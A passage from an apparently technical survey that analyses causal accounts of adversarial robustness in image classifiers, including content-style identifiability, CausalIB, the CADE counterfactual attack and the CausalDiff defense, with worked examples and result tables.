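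A representation that used style would differ between a picture and its copy, so the first term removes style. A constant representation would also make that term zero, but the entropy term rules it out by favoring representations that keep as much content as possible. The positive density condition prevents the network from using style to infer content. If no cow ever stood on sand and the augmentation changed the ground's greenness only slightly, a network could infer the animal from the ground and still give the picture and its copy the same output. In the theory, strong dependence between content and style is harmless as long as exceptions, such as cows on sand, exist.

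In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the learned representation predicted content almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.98 in all four settings. Its R² for style was 0.07 when all variables were independent and 0.80 when content caused style. Much of the 0.80 is expected, because content itself predicts style in that setting. But the R² for style was 0.37 even when variables were correlated only within the content block and within the style block, which suggests that the representation also captures some style.

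von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a cow, a hare and a teapot, and let some properties depend on the object. A hare, for instance, tends to match its background, as real snowshoe hares do. The table gives scores for predicting two of the hidden causes from the representation, where 1 is perfect.

| How the copies differ | Object class | Background hue |
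|---|---|---|
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Rotation of the image | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Renderer changes positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background hue perfectly but identified the object's class no better than by guessing among seven classes. Cropping does not change the object's class, so the class should count as content, and this result departs from the theory. Part of the reason is that image edits do not correspond exactly to changes in the style variables. Rotating an image also moves the object, and color distortion produces combinations of colors that the renderer cannot, because it represents hue with a single number. When the renderer itself changed the hidden style variables, the network always kept the class.

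Later theory has weakened the conditions for other kinds of data. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) separates content from style using images from several domains whose styles vary enough, again without requiring the hidden variables to be statistically independent.

### Independence in ReLIC

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier causal account of augmentation, in which content and style are independent causes of the image and content alone causes the labels of later tasks. The paper proposed ReLIC, a method that trains a network to recognize which original picture an augmented copy came from. ReLIC also penalizes differences in the network's predicted probabilities between augmentations.

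Mitrovic and colleagues say that independence of content and style means that changes of style preserve content. But changes of style preserve content whenever no arrow leads from style to content, even if content causes style and the two are therefore dependent. Independence is a stronger assumption, and it conflicts with their aim of ignoring features that merely correlate with the labels because, as in CausalAdv, it rules out a background that usually accompanies a class.

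They also describe an augmentation as a hard intervention that sets the style to a fixed value. That fits converting a picture to gray, which always removes the color, but not rotating it by 90 degrees, because the result depends on how the animal was standing. A soft intervention describes both. The method hardly depends on this difference, and it improved robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur. Its error on a corrupted version of ImageNet was 4.9 points lower than that of an ordinary supervised network.

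### Attacks when content causes style

von Kügelgen and colleagues do not define an attack, but their equations suggest one. The attacker replaces the equation for style with a mechanism that looks for the most damaging style within a permitted set $B(S)$:

$$S_{adv} = \arg\max_{s' \in B(S)} L\big(f_\theta(g(C, s')), Y\big)$$

If the label depends only on content, a classifier that uses only $r(X)$ is immune to adversarial changes in style, because $r$ gives the same output for every style. The paper also notes that using only content is optimal when style may change adversarially.

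A pixel perturbation is not an attack of this kind. The rendered images have 11 hidden variables but 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 color values, so the possible images form an 11-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. PGD can change each color value separately, so the perturbed image will almost always lie off that surface. No values of $C$ and $S$ then produce it, so it has no content or style in the model, and the theorem places no limit on what the network does with it.

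For example, suppose each picture consists of three numbers, $(C, C, S)$, with content spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network computes $r(x) = x_1 + 20\,(x_2 - x_1)$. The first two numbers are always equal, so $r$ returns the content exactly and ignores style, which makes it an optimal solution of the training problem. For a cow with $C = 0.70$, changing the first two numbers to 0.71 and 0.69 lowers the output to 0.31, so a classifier that answers "cow" above 0.5 gets it wrong. Each number changes by only 0.01, well within a limit of 8/255.

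*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the ReLIC graph with a separate path, on which the image and the network's parameters cause the attacked image. Adding the perturbation to the style variables instead would not help, because the model would then have more hidden variables than pixels and $g$ could not be invertible. The label has no arrow into the perturbation because the training pictures are unlabeled. The method still trains on attacked pictures, and adds a penalty that makes the predictions independent of the augmentation. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs, the best earlier method of this type had a robust accuracy of 46.49% and an accuracy of 69.59% on unaltered pictures, and the new method raised these to 47.66% and 72.30%.

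### Style as a common cause of image and label

Hua and colleagues use a graph without a separate variable for content. The image $X$ causes $Y$, and style $S$ causes both, which adds the path $X \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$. They took this structure from *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, in which Tang, Tao and Zhang call the confounder $C$. Their example of such a style is the grass behind a dog.

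The confounding path makes seeing an image different from setting it:

$$P(Y\mid X=x)=\sum_s P(Y\mid x,s)\,P(s\mid x) \qquad P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_s P(Y\mid x,s)\,P(s)$$

An observed image is evidence about its style, and the style is evidence about the label, so the formula on the left weights each style by its probability given the image. If someone sets the pixels by hand, the image is not evidence about $S$, and each style keeps its ordinary probability. In a linear example, let $x = s + u_x$ and $y = x + s + u_y$, where $s$ and $u_x$ are independent and have the same variance. Raising $x$ by 1 raises $y$ by 1. But a regression of $y$ on $x$ has a slope of 1.5, because larger values of $x$ tend to come with larger values of $s$.

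This gives a plausible reason for targeting $P(Y \mid do(X))$ in a defense, since an attacker who edits a finished picture sets $X$ and leaves $S$ unchanged. Tang, Tao and Zhang accordingly define the attack as a search for the perturbation that maximizes how far a wrong label's probability under $P(Y \mid X)$ exceeds its probability under $P(Y \mid do(X))$, while keeping the latter fixed. They illustrate this with artificial pictures that combine geometric shapes with colored blocks correlated with the class. PGD attacks mainly altered the blocks on an ordinary network and the shapes on theirs.

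The experiment shows that attacks exploit a confounder that the experimenter built in, but not that confounding explains the vulnerability of networks trained on ordinary photographs. The attack on the two-number pictures used above for CausalAdv succeeded without any confounder, whereas the definition would imply that there is then nothing to attack, because the two distributions coincide.

### What could justify an arrow from style to label

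If $S$ causes the label $Y$, it is not style in the usual sense, and a classifier that uses it is using a cause of the label. Hua and colleagues call $Y$ the "prediction", which makes the arrow from $S$ to $Y$ harder to defend, because a network receives only pixels and style can affect its prediction only through the image.

If $Y$ is the label in the dataset, one possible justification for the arrow is the way people select photographs. Suppose a collector keeps pictures of cows only when the cows stand on grass, because those look more typical. Grass and the label "cow" are then correlated in the collection, although the grass did not cause any label. Selection is a collider here. The arrow reproduces this correlation, but it wrongly implies that some cows would lose their label under the intervention do(S = beach).

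Annotators' habits are a better justification for letting style influence the label. An annotator who is unsure about a blurred animal may choose "cow" because of the meadow, so the meadow influences the label. But that influence runs through the image the annotator sees. A separate arrow from $S$ to $Y$ makes sense only if the annotator knew something that the classifier's image leaves out, for instance because the annotator saw the sharp original and the classifier gets a thumbnail. A later section discusses how the labeling process changes what counts as a robust classifier.

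A text-classification model from the same year uses the same path. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of professional film reviewers, who tend to use more jargon and judge more strictly. An attacker could mislead a classifier by adding jargon to a positive review. The example is convincing, but its common cause is the reviewer's profession. Jargon is an effect of the profession and does not lower anyone's opinion of a film. The paper uses one variable for both the cause of the strict verdict and the words that the attacker manipulates.

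The formula for $P(Y \mid do(X))$ holds even without the disputed arrow. If the place where someone took the photograph influences both style and label, the path is X ← S ← place → Y, and averaging over styles still blocks it. However, the formula requires the arrow from image to label. In the CausalAdv graph, content causes both the image and the label, so editing the pixels has no effect on the label. $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is then the same for every picture, which makes it useless for classification.

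### The instrumental variable and the training loss

Nobody records the style of training pictures, so the formula cannot be applied directly. An instrumental variable $R$ avoids this problem if it changes the image, is independent of the confounder, and affects the label only through the image. In the linear example, adding 0.1 to $x$ while $s$ stays fixed raises $y$ by 0.1, and the ratio of the two changes gives the correct slope of 1 without knowing $s$. Tang, Tao and Zhang's instrument is a set of masks that, like the human retina, keep some regions of a picture sharper than others. Hua and colleagues instead add random noise to the features inside the network. The noise is independent of style because a computer generates it.

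They combine this with the information bottleneck, a training method that looks for a representation $Z$ that keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the image. The loss of their method, CausalIB, is

$$-I(Z;Y)+\alpha\,I(Z;X)+\beta\sum_{i\neq j}\|w_i-w_j\| \qquad w_i=\frac{Y[X=x_{r_i}]-Y[X=x]}{r_i}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between two variables, $r_i$ is one draw of the noise, and $w_i$ is the resulting estimate of the image's effect. The last term asks different draws to give the same estimate.

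Estimating an effect on the label with an instrument requires observing how the label responds, but nobody relabels the noisy images. CausalIB uses the network's own output for $Y[X=x_{r_i}]$, so $w_i$ measures how sensitive the network is to noise. For example, if the output is five times a single feature that reflects only style, every draw gives an estimate of 5 and the penalty is zero. The penalty discourages outputs that respond nonlinearly to noise, which may well improve robustness, but it cannot distinguish style from content.

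### Accuracy of CausalIB under attack

Hua and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. VIB is the usual way of training with an information bottleneck, and CiiV is the method of Tang, Tao and Zhang.

| Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.06 | 30.48 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
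| VIB | 91.93 | 41.89 | 22.81 | 18.60 |
| CiiV | 89.50 | 52.95 | 33.62 | 26.33 |
| CausalIB | 91.76 | 54.11 | 35.89 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial training with PGD-20 | 85.39 | 65.91 | 61.20 | not reported |

CausalIB improves on VIB by ten points under AutoAttack with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is good evidence that the extra penalty helps. Its lead over CiiV is less informative, because CiiV had scored much higher in earlier work. With a ResNet-34, Hua and colleagues measured 33.14% for CiiV under AutoAttack and 34.32% for CausalIB, while Tang, Tao and Zhang had reported 43.23% for CiiV on the smaller ResNet-18. The figure for adversarial training is also surprising, since it is nine points higher than the one Zhang and colleagues measured for the more modern ResNet-18 under the same kind of attack. The PGD attack used here may have been weaker.

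For MNIST, the network had three fully connected layers, and the budget for FGSM and PGD-20 was 50/255. CausalIB reached 81.07% accuracy under FGSM and 53.71% under PGD-20, compared with 66.06% and 41.84% for VIB, and 78.31% and 69.84% for adversarial training with PGD-20. In a separate test under PGD-20, the bottleneck alone reached 38.98% and the causal penalty alone 16.88%, so most of the robustness on MNIST came from the bottleneck.

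Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that the robustness of such models is largely an illusion. They attacked variational information bottleneck (VIB) networks on MNIST with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.2 (about 50/255), using many random starting points. With enough restarts, accuracy fell to zero. The networks' loss surfaces were so irregular that a single run often missed the adversarial examples.

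Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on an artificial task with two features. The sign of the first always matched the label, and reversing it usually required a large shift. The sign of the second matched the label 90% of the time, but a shift of 1 was enough to reverse it. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first feature, but the trained classifier used both and could be attacked by shifting only the second.

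Hua and colleagues cite this work and argue that CausalIB does not have the problem. Two of their four checks both show that FGSM does less damage than PGD-20. Another is that black-box attacks do less damage than attacks with full access, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracies under PGD-20 were 36.02% and 35.89%, which differ by far less than the variation between runs. AutoAttack is a stronger test, and the 28.7% on CIFAR-10 is their most reliable result. On MNIST, however, they ran AutoAttack only at 8/255, where even the undefended network kept 56.01% accuracy. The 95.10% they report for CausalIB therefore does not show whether it would withstand many restarts at 50/255.

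## CADE: attacks that follow the causal model of the data

A model in which content causes style implies an attack on the hidden style variables, but von Kügelgen and colleagues did not build one. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; published at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in 2024) introduces CADE, short for "counterfactual adversarial examples", a method for building such attacks. Cai and colleagues object that most attacks treat features as if an attacker could change each one separately. A loan applicant who raises her income also lowers her debt-to-income ratio, so no real application would combine the new income with the old ratio. CADE uses a causal graph to decide which variables to change and to work out what else changes as a result.

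### A linear example

The example has a numerical label $y$, one cause $x_1$ of $y$, one effect $x_2$ of $y$, and a variable $x_3$ that also influences $x_2$. For instance, $y$ could be the severity of an infection, $x_1$ the patient's exposure to the virus, $x_2$ a thermometer reading and $x_3$ the warmth of the room.

$$x_1:=u_1 \qquad y:=a x_1+u_y \qquad x_2:=b x_3+c y+u_2 \qquad x_3:=u_3$$

With unlimited data, a linear regression of $y$ on the other three variables gives the weights

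$$w=\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2+\sigma_y^2c^2}\left(\sigma_2^2 a,\;\; \sigma_y^2 c,\;\; -\sigma_y^2 bc\right)$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $u_y$ and $u_2$. If all coefficients and variances are 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and -0.5. Exposure alone estimates the severity with an error variance of 1. So does the thermometer reading minus the warmth of the room, and the regression averages the two estimates.

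Cai and colleagues call the weights (1, 0, 0) the most robust choice, because they use only the cause of the label. The table shows what happens to a patient with exposure 2, severity 2 and room warmth 1, whose thermometer reads 4 because $u_2$ is 1. Severity stays at 2 in every row.

| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Regression | Weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
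| Hold the thermometer to a lamp ($x_2$ rises by 2) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Heat the room ($x_3$ rises by 2, and so does $x_2$) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Falsify the record of the room's warmth ($x_3$ alone rises by 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

Shifting the label's effect by $\eta$ moves the prediction by $0.5\eta$. Heating the room by $\eta$ does not move it, because the thermometer rises by the same amount and the weights 0.5 and -0.5 cancel. The last row shows the kind of attack that CADE is meant to replace, which changes a cause but leaves its effect unchanged. This attack moves the prediction, but it creates a record that the equations would not produce.

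An attacker could also raise the patient's exposure. The severity would then rise by $\eta$, the reading would rise with it, and the prediction would also rise by $\eta$. The regression would make no new mistake, so Cai and colleagues do not count interventions on the label or its causes as attacks. Deep CAMA's definition of a valid attack also excludes changes to the label.

When nobody attacks, the robust weights have an expected squared error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the regression. A fixed shift of $\eta$ in the thermometer reading raises the regression's error to $0.5+0.25\eta^2$, so the robust weights are better only for shifts above about 1.4.

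The best weights also depend on which variables the attacker can intervene on. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) gives a theorem about the "stable blanket", the set of variables a predictor should use when certain interventions may occur. This set consists of the label's causes, the label's effects that the interventions do not disturb, and the other causes of those effects. If the attacker can only heat the room, the set includes all three variables and ordinary regression is the right choice. If the attacker can reach the thermometer, only exposure remains in the set. The theorem assumes no hidden variables, which *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) takes as its baseline case.

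### Three propositions about where to attack

Cai and colleagues generalize the example to nonlinear models. They write $M$ for the original structural causal model and $M'$ for the model after an intervention. The room's warmth is a co-parent of the label, like the medicine in deep CAMA's flu example.

- Proposition 1: $p_M(y\mid x)=p_M(y\mid \mathrm{Mb}_y)$, where $\mathrm{Mb}_y$, the Markov blanket, contains the label's causes, effects and co-parents. Once a predictor has these, the remaining variables add nothing.
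- Proposition 2: an intervention on an effect of the label gives $p_{M'}(y\mid x)\neq p_M(y\mid x)$. An intervention on a co-parent that is not itself an effect of the label gives $p_{M'}(y\mid x)= p_M(y\mid x)$.
- Proposition 3 concerns hidden variables $z$, which include the label and produce the image through $x=g(z,u_x)$. If an intervention on the equations for $z$ leads to $p_{M'}(y\mid x)\neq p_M(y\mid x)$, then it must also have changed the joint distribution $p(z)$.

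Proposition 2 and deep CAMA's robustness to shifted co-parents follow from the same Bayes formula. Replacing a co-parent's equation leaves both factors of that formula unchanged, but replacing an effect's equation removes or alters one of them.

When $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, the best predictor stays the best, but it can become less accurate. Suppose the thermometer cannot show more than 42 degrees, and someone heats the room until every patient's reading hits that limit. The reading then gives no information about the illness, so even the best predictor loses accuracy, although the intervention affected only a co-parent. This doesn't happen in the linear example because its errors have the same size in every room.

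As with deep CAMA, the guarantee also fails if the attacker's choice depends on the label, for instance if someone heats the room only for healthy patients.

### Observed and hidden co-parents

Heating the room did not change the regression's prediction because the regression had the room's warmth as an input and could subtract it. If nobody records the warmth, the thermometer reading becomes a noisier sign of illness, and the best weights for exposure and the reading are 2/3 and 1/3. Heating the room by $\eta$ now raises the prediction by $\eta/3$. The graph and the intervention have not changed, so the attack succeeds only because the co-parent, the room's warmth, is hidden.

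Style in a photograph is usually hidden in this sense. The image is an effect of the animal and of the ground, so the ground is a co-parent of the animal, but the classifier receives only pixels. The conditional distribution it tries to learn is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\int p_g(x\mid y,z)\,p_f(y,z)\,dz}{\int\!\!\int p_g(x\mid y',z)\,p_f(y',z)\,dz\,dy'}$$

where $z$ now stands for the hidden variables other than the label. The factor $p_f(y,z)$ describes how often each animal appears with each style. It does not cancel, so a shift in style can change the probability of "cow" for the very same picture. Proposition 3 follows directly from this formula: if neither $g$ nor the distribution of hidden variables changes, nothing on the right-hand side does.

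The converse, that changing $p(z)$ does change $p(y\mid x)$, would be more useful to an attacker. Cai and colleagues argue that it holds in most cases, because exceptions would require coincidental cancellations. But sharp photographs are an ordinary exception, because they identify the animal whatever the distribution of grounds. A later section uses a two-pixel example to distinguish this case from the one in which the image loses information.

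The CADE paper's introductory example appears to fall under the exception. A network trained on cars that stand on the ground labels a car in space as a satellite. A clear picture of a car in space is still a picture of a car, so $p(y\mid x)$ need not have changed. The network fails because its training did not teach it how to label such pictures. Attacks on hidden variables can exploit both this gap in training and changes in $p(y\mid x)$, but the propositions cover only the latter.

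### Computing a counterfactual attack

CADE computes a counterfactual for each example it attacks. Cai and colleagues describe the causal model with an invertible function $f$, which acts on each variable separately, and a matrix $A$ of weights for the arrows in the graph:

$$f(x)=A^\top f(x)+u$$

They then follow the standard procedure for counterfactuals, which has three steps:

1. Abduction recovers the noise terms from the observed example, $u=(I-A^\top)f(x)$. For the patient above, this gives $u_2=4-1-2=1$.
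2. Action sets the chosen variables to new values, for example the room's warmth to 3.
3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream with the old noise. The reading becomes $3+2+1=6$.

If a chain of several arrows starts at the changed variable, CADE repeats the prediction step until the change reaches the end of the chain.

An attacker with access to the classifier repeats the last two steps in a loop. Each round moves the chosen variables in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, limits the total shift to a budget, and updates the variables that depend on them. The gradient is computed only for the chosen variables, with the others held fixed. In the linear example, the gradient for the room's warmth is therefore not zero, although heating the room has no total effect on the prediction. When a variable's direct and total influence have opposite signs, this search could move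 the variable in the wrong direction.

An attacker without access to the classifier can transfer examples from a substitute network. CADE can also work without any network by randomly shifting variables that should matter according to the propositions.

CADE needs an additional model for images because their hidden variables are not recorded. It uses DEAR, a model designed for factors that cause one another, from *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2020). An encoder converts the image into a list of factors, the three steps change those factors, and a decoder generates a new image from them. The first few factors follow a causal graph and correspond to named properties, such as a person's smile. The others capture whatever else the decoder needs and are not in the graph.

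### Results on synthetic measurements

The cleanest test has no images. Cai and colleagues generated data with two causes of the label, $P_1$ and $P_2$, a co-parent $CP$ and two effects, all with noise of variance 1:

$$y:=P_1+P_2+u_y \qquad C_1:=CP+4y+u_{C1} \qquad C_2:=C_1+y+u_{C2}$$

Two further variables, a common cause of $P_1$ and $P_2$ and a common effect of $C_1$ and $C_2$, add no information about $y$ once the others are known. The best linear prediction follows from weighting each source of information by its precision:

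$$\hat y=\tfrac{1}{18}\left[(P_1+P_2)+4\,(C_1-CP)+(C_2-C_1)\right]$$

Shifting $C_1$ alone by $\eta$ moves this prediction by $3\eta/18$. If $C_2$ rises along with $C_1$, as the equations require, the prediction moves by $4\eta/18$, a third more. Shifting both effects by $\eta$ also moves it by $4\eta/18$. Shifting the co-parent along with its consequences leaves the prediction unchanged.

The experimental results match this arithmetic. Cai and colleagues attacked a linear model and a small neural network, each with and without adversarial training. Intervening on the co-parent had no effect on any of them. Intervening on $C_1$ did about as much damage as intervening on both effects, and more when the attack included the consequences. So following the causal model need not weaken an attack, although it would in a graph where the consequences counteract the change.

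Robustness reduces accuracy much more in this example. Predicting $y$ from its causes alone has an error variance of 1, compared with 1/18 for the full prediction. But a shift in $C_1$ of about 4.4, less than half its standard deviation, is enough to make the full prediction less accurate than the one from causes alone.

### Results on images

The Pendulum dataset consists of synthetic drawings of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The angles of the pendulum and the light determine the length and position of the shadow. The classifier has to assign the pendulum's angle, which varies over 45 degrees, to one of 50 classes. If the classes are equally wide, each covers 0.9 degrees. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to decide whether a person is young.

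Cai and colleagues tested two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and adversarially trained versions of both. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for adversarial examples computed on the ordinary ResNet-50. SAE and ACE are earlier attacks that change an image's colors without limiting each pixel to a small change.

| Attack | Pendulum: ResNet-50 | Pendulum: adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Pendulum: VGG-16 | CelebA: ResNet-50 | CelebA: adversarially trained ResNet-50 | CelebA: VGG-16 |
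|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 51.2 |
| SAE | 100.0 | 37.2 | 83.5 | 77.0 | 24.1 | 16.9 |
| ACE | 100.0 | 0.3 | 22.1 | 99.8 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| CADE, all factors except the label | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 75.8 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| CADE, light angle only | 75.3 | 72.8 | 76.8 | – | – | – |
| CADE, all factors, random shifts | 87.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 |

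With full access to the network, CADE is no stronger than the pixel attacks, and on CelebA it is clearly weaker than PGD. Cai and colleagues suggest that their CelebA graph is incomplete, which limits how far an intervention can change a face. CADE's advantage is in transfer, above all to the adversarially trained networks. This is plausible because those networks were trained to resist pixel changes of at most 8/255 on Pendulum and 4/255 on CelebA, and moving a shadow changes pixels by much more. The table does not rank the attacks by strength, because CADE could shift each factor by up to 30% of its range on Pendulum and 70% on CelebA, and no common scale relates these budgets to a pixel budget.

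Attacks on the light angle, a co-parent of the pendulum's angle, succeeded in 75.3% of cases, less often than attacks on the shadow's length (98.6%) or position (95.0%). That is still a very high rate for an attack that was expected to do little. Random shifts of the light also fooled the ResNet-50 in 57.7% of cases.

Cai and colleagues then repeated the random attack using the program that draws the pendulum pictures, without an encoder or decoder. The success rate for the light angle dropped to almost zero, while shifts of the shadow still worked. They attribute the difference partly to the gradient, which the simulator attack didn't use, and partly to networks that overfit to perfect drawings and fail on imperfect generated ones. The gradient can't explain the 57.7%, since that attack was random too, so much of CADE's measured success on Pendulum probably comes from flaws in the generated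 pictures. The error rate on pictures that pass through the encoder and decoder without any intervention would show how much, but the results tables don't include it.

Cai and colleagues use Proposition 3 to explain why changing the light angle is harmless, arguing that the intervention leaves the structure of the hidden variables intact. However, random shifts alter the distribution of light angles, so the proposition does not guarantee safety. A better explanation is that the pendulum and its shadow together reveal where the light is. The classifier can therefore in effect observe this co-parent, like the regression that has a record of the room's warmth.

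The successful shadow attacks also qualify the claim that CADE produces more realistic examples. A shadow that moves while the pendulum and the light stay fixed violates the law of projection. Proposition 2 implies that some violation of this kind is unavoidable, since an attack on an effect works by breaking the mechanism that ties the effect to the label. CADE only keeps variables further downstream consistent with the change.

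### Whether the attacked pictures keep their label

CADE never changes the label or its causes in the causal graph, but the decoder redraws the whole image, so the result may no longer match its label. If the redrawn pendulum hangs one degree further to the left, it belongs to a different class, and a classifier that correctly reports the new angle counts as fooled. The simulator avoids this problem, which is another reason to trust its results more.

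For faces, the difficulty is that CelebA's "young" label records how old people look. CADE shifts gender, receding hairline, makeup, chubbiness and eye bags, the other five factors in its graph. Someone with a fuller hairline and no eye bags may well look young, so an intervention that leaves age unchanged can still change the label an annotator would give. Cai and colleagues interpret one attacked face as more feminine but still balding, a combination the classifier had presumably rarely seen. They don't report whether people still agreed on its age.

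In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the unaltered photographs. The two labelers disagreed about "young" for 169 faces, compared with 3 for eyeglasses. Random CADE shifts succeeded on about 26% of faces, and a substantial part of that 26% could be faces whose label was unclear before the shift.

Asking people is the obvious remedy. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define adversarial examples without a pixel budget partly by requiring that the label most annotators choose stay the same after the change. Such checks are feasible for thousands of pictures. In a test described in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labeled each of 4,800 attacked pictures, mostly of indoor and outdoor scenes, and the majority chose the original label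 for 99.2% of them. Cai and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that their pictures are realistic.

### Where the causal graph comes from

Cai and colleagues wrote the equations for the synthetic measurements, and the graph for Pendulum follows from the laws of projection. For CelebA they used a graph from Shen and colleagues, who based it on common knowledge. DEAR can learn the strength of each arrow, but it needs some images with labeled factors and a list of permitted arrows that includes all the true ones. At a minimum, the user must know the order in which the factors can cause one another.

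Shen and colleagues tested DEAR with less information. On Pendulum, DEAR recovered the correct graph from the causal order alone. On CelebA, the causal order was not enough, and DEAR wrongly learned a strong arrow from "young" to gender, perhaps because of how people had selected the photographs. Hidden confounders are another problem. For example, staying up late can give someone both eye bags and a chubby face, although neither causes the other. When Shen and colleagues ruled out some false arrows in advance, DEAR largely recovered the graph they considered correct, but nobody can check that graph for real faces.

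An error in the graph can make a harmless change look like a successful attack. Suppose an attacker mistakes exposure for an effect of the infection and raises it by 2. The patient's severity and the regression's prediction both rise by 2, but the attacker believes the severity has not changed and records a large error. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the causal model remains an open problem and plan to study attacks with only partial causal knowledge.

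For tabular data, rules can replace part of the graph. *CaFA* (2025) keeps altered records plausible with constraints on the structure of the data and automatically mined rules about which values cannot occur together. Such a rule could catch the loan application with a new income and an old debt-to-income ratio. But it doesn't specify which variable causes which, so it cannot distinguish a cause of the label from an effect. An attacker who relies on it alone therefore doesn't know whether the correct label has changed.

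## CausalDiff: separating the causes of the label with a diffusion model

CADE uses a generative model to build attacks, whereas *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one to resist them. The group is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is separate from the teams behind CausalAdv and deep CAMA. Their classifier is trained without attacked images. It separates the causes of an image's label from everything else in the image and predicts the label from those causes alone. The group reports 83.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, above the RobustBench record of 75.28%. RobustBench would not list CausalDiff, because the method uses randomness and optimizes at test time. Later work on related defenses gives good reason to doubt the 83.01% figure.

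### Generating pictures by removing noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise. In training, a computer mixes a picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict the noise from the mixture:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon \qquad \text{loss}=\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, so almost nothing of the picture remains at late steps. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

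The denoising error also indicates how typical a picture is. Up to a constant, the negative of the average error is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the picture. CausalDiff relies on this at test time, when it changes an attacked picture to make it easier to denoise.

### The graph and the networks

The causal model is the CausalAdv graph without the perturbation, so content and style are again independent:

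$$p(c,s,x,y)=p(c)\,p(s)\,p(x\mid c,s)\,p(y\mid c)$$

Zhang and colleagues call the content $S$ the label-causative factors and the style $Z$ the label-non-causative factors. In an image of a horse, the content includes the eyes, ears, nose and mouth, while the style includes the fur color and background.

The graph used for training leaves the attacker out, because a model of one kind of attack might not help against others. The trained model is meant to treat any perturbation as part of the style.

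Three networks implement the graph. An encoder estimates the content and style factors from a picture, a diffusion model denoises the picture with the factors as extra inputs, and a small classifier predicts the label from the content factor. The diffusion model multiplies its features by the style factor and adds the content factor to them. The idea is that adding a vector can change what the features represent, while scaling them only changes how they represent it. The graph does not imply this design choice.

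### The objective, term by term

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, for example in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero when they are independent. Zhang and colleagues want the factors to carry as much information as possible about the picture and its label together:

$$I(X,Y;C,S)=I(X;C,S)+I(Y;C)-I(C;S)-I(X;Y)$$

The dataset alone determines the last term, so they drop it. They then limit how much the factors may record about the picture, which gives the causal information bottleneck, an objective that shares only its name with the CausalIB method of Hua and colleagues:

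$$I(X;C,S)+I(Y;C)-I(C;S)-\lambda\,I(X;C,S)$$

None of these quantities can be computed exactly, so the training loss replaces each with a bound or an estimate.

- $I(X;C,S)$ rewards factors from which the picture can be rebuilt. The loss uses the diffusion model's denoising error when it receives the factors.
- $I(Y;C)$ rewards content that predicts the label, through the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
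- $-I(C;S)$ penalizes overlap between the factors. An additional network predicts a picture's content from its style, and the penalty measures how much better the prediction fits that picture's content than the content of other pictures. If this network predicts badly, the penalty can be close to zero even when the factors overlap.
- $-\lambda I(X;C,S)$ discourages the factors from recording every detail. The loss penalizes the divergence between the encoder's distribution over factors and a fixed prior, such as a standard normal distribution.

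The first and last terms oppose each other. If both were computed exactly, they would add up to $(1-\lambda)I(X;C,S)$, which would still reward more information for any $\lambda$ below 1. The bottleneck therefore has a distinct effect only because the loss uses a different bound for each term.

The third term does not follow from the graph either. If content and style are independent, $I(C;S)$ is zero and the formula is correct without it. The term appears in the derivation because the joint distribution of the two factors is written as a product in one place but not in another. It makes more sense as an added penalty that pushes the learned factors toward the independence the graph assumes.

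A small example shows what this penalty can and cannot do. Suppose that two fair coin tosses determine the animal (cow or dog) and the ground (grass or sand), the picture shows both clearly, and the label is the animal. The table gives the terms in bits for four ways of dividing the information.

| Content factor holds | Style factor holds | $I(X;C,S)$ | $I(Y;C)$ | $I(C;S)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
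| Animal | Ground | 2 | 1 | 0 | $3-2\lambda$ |
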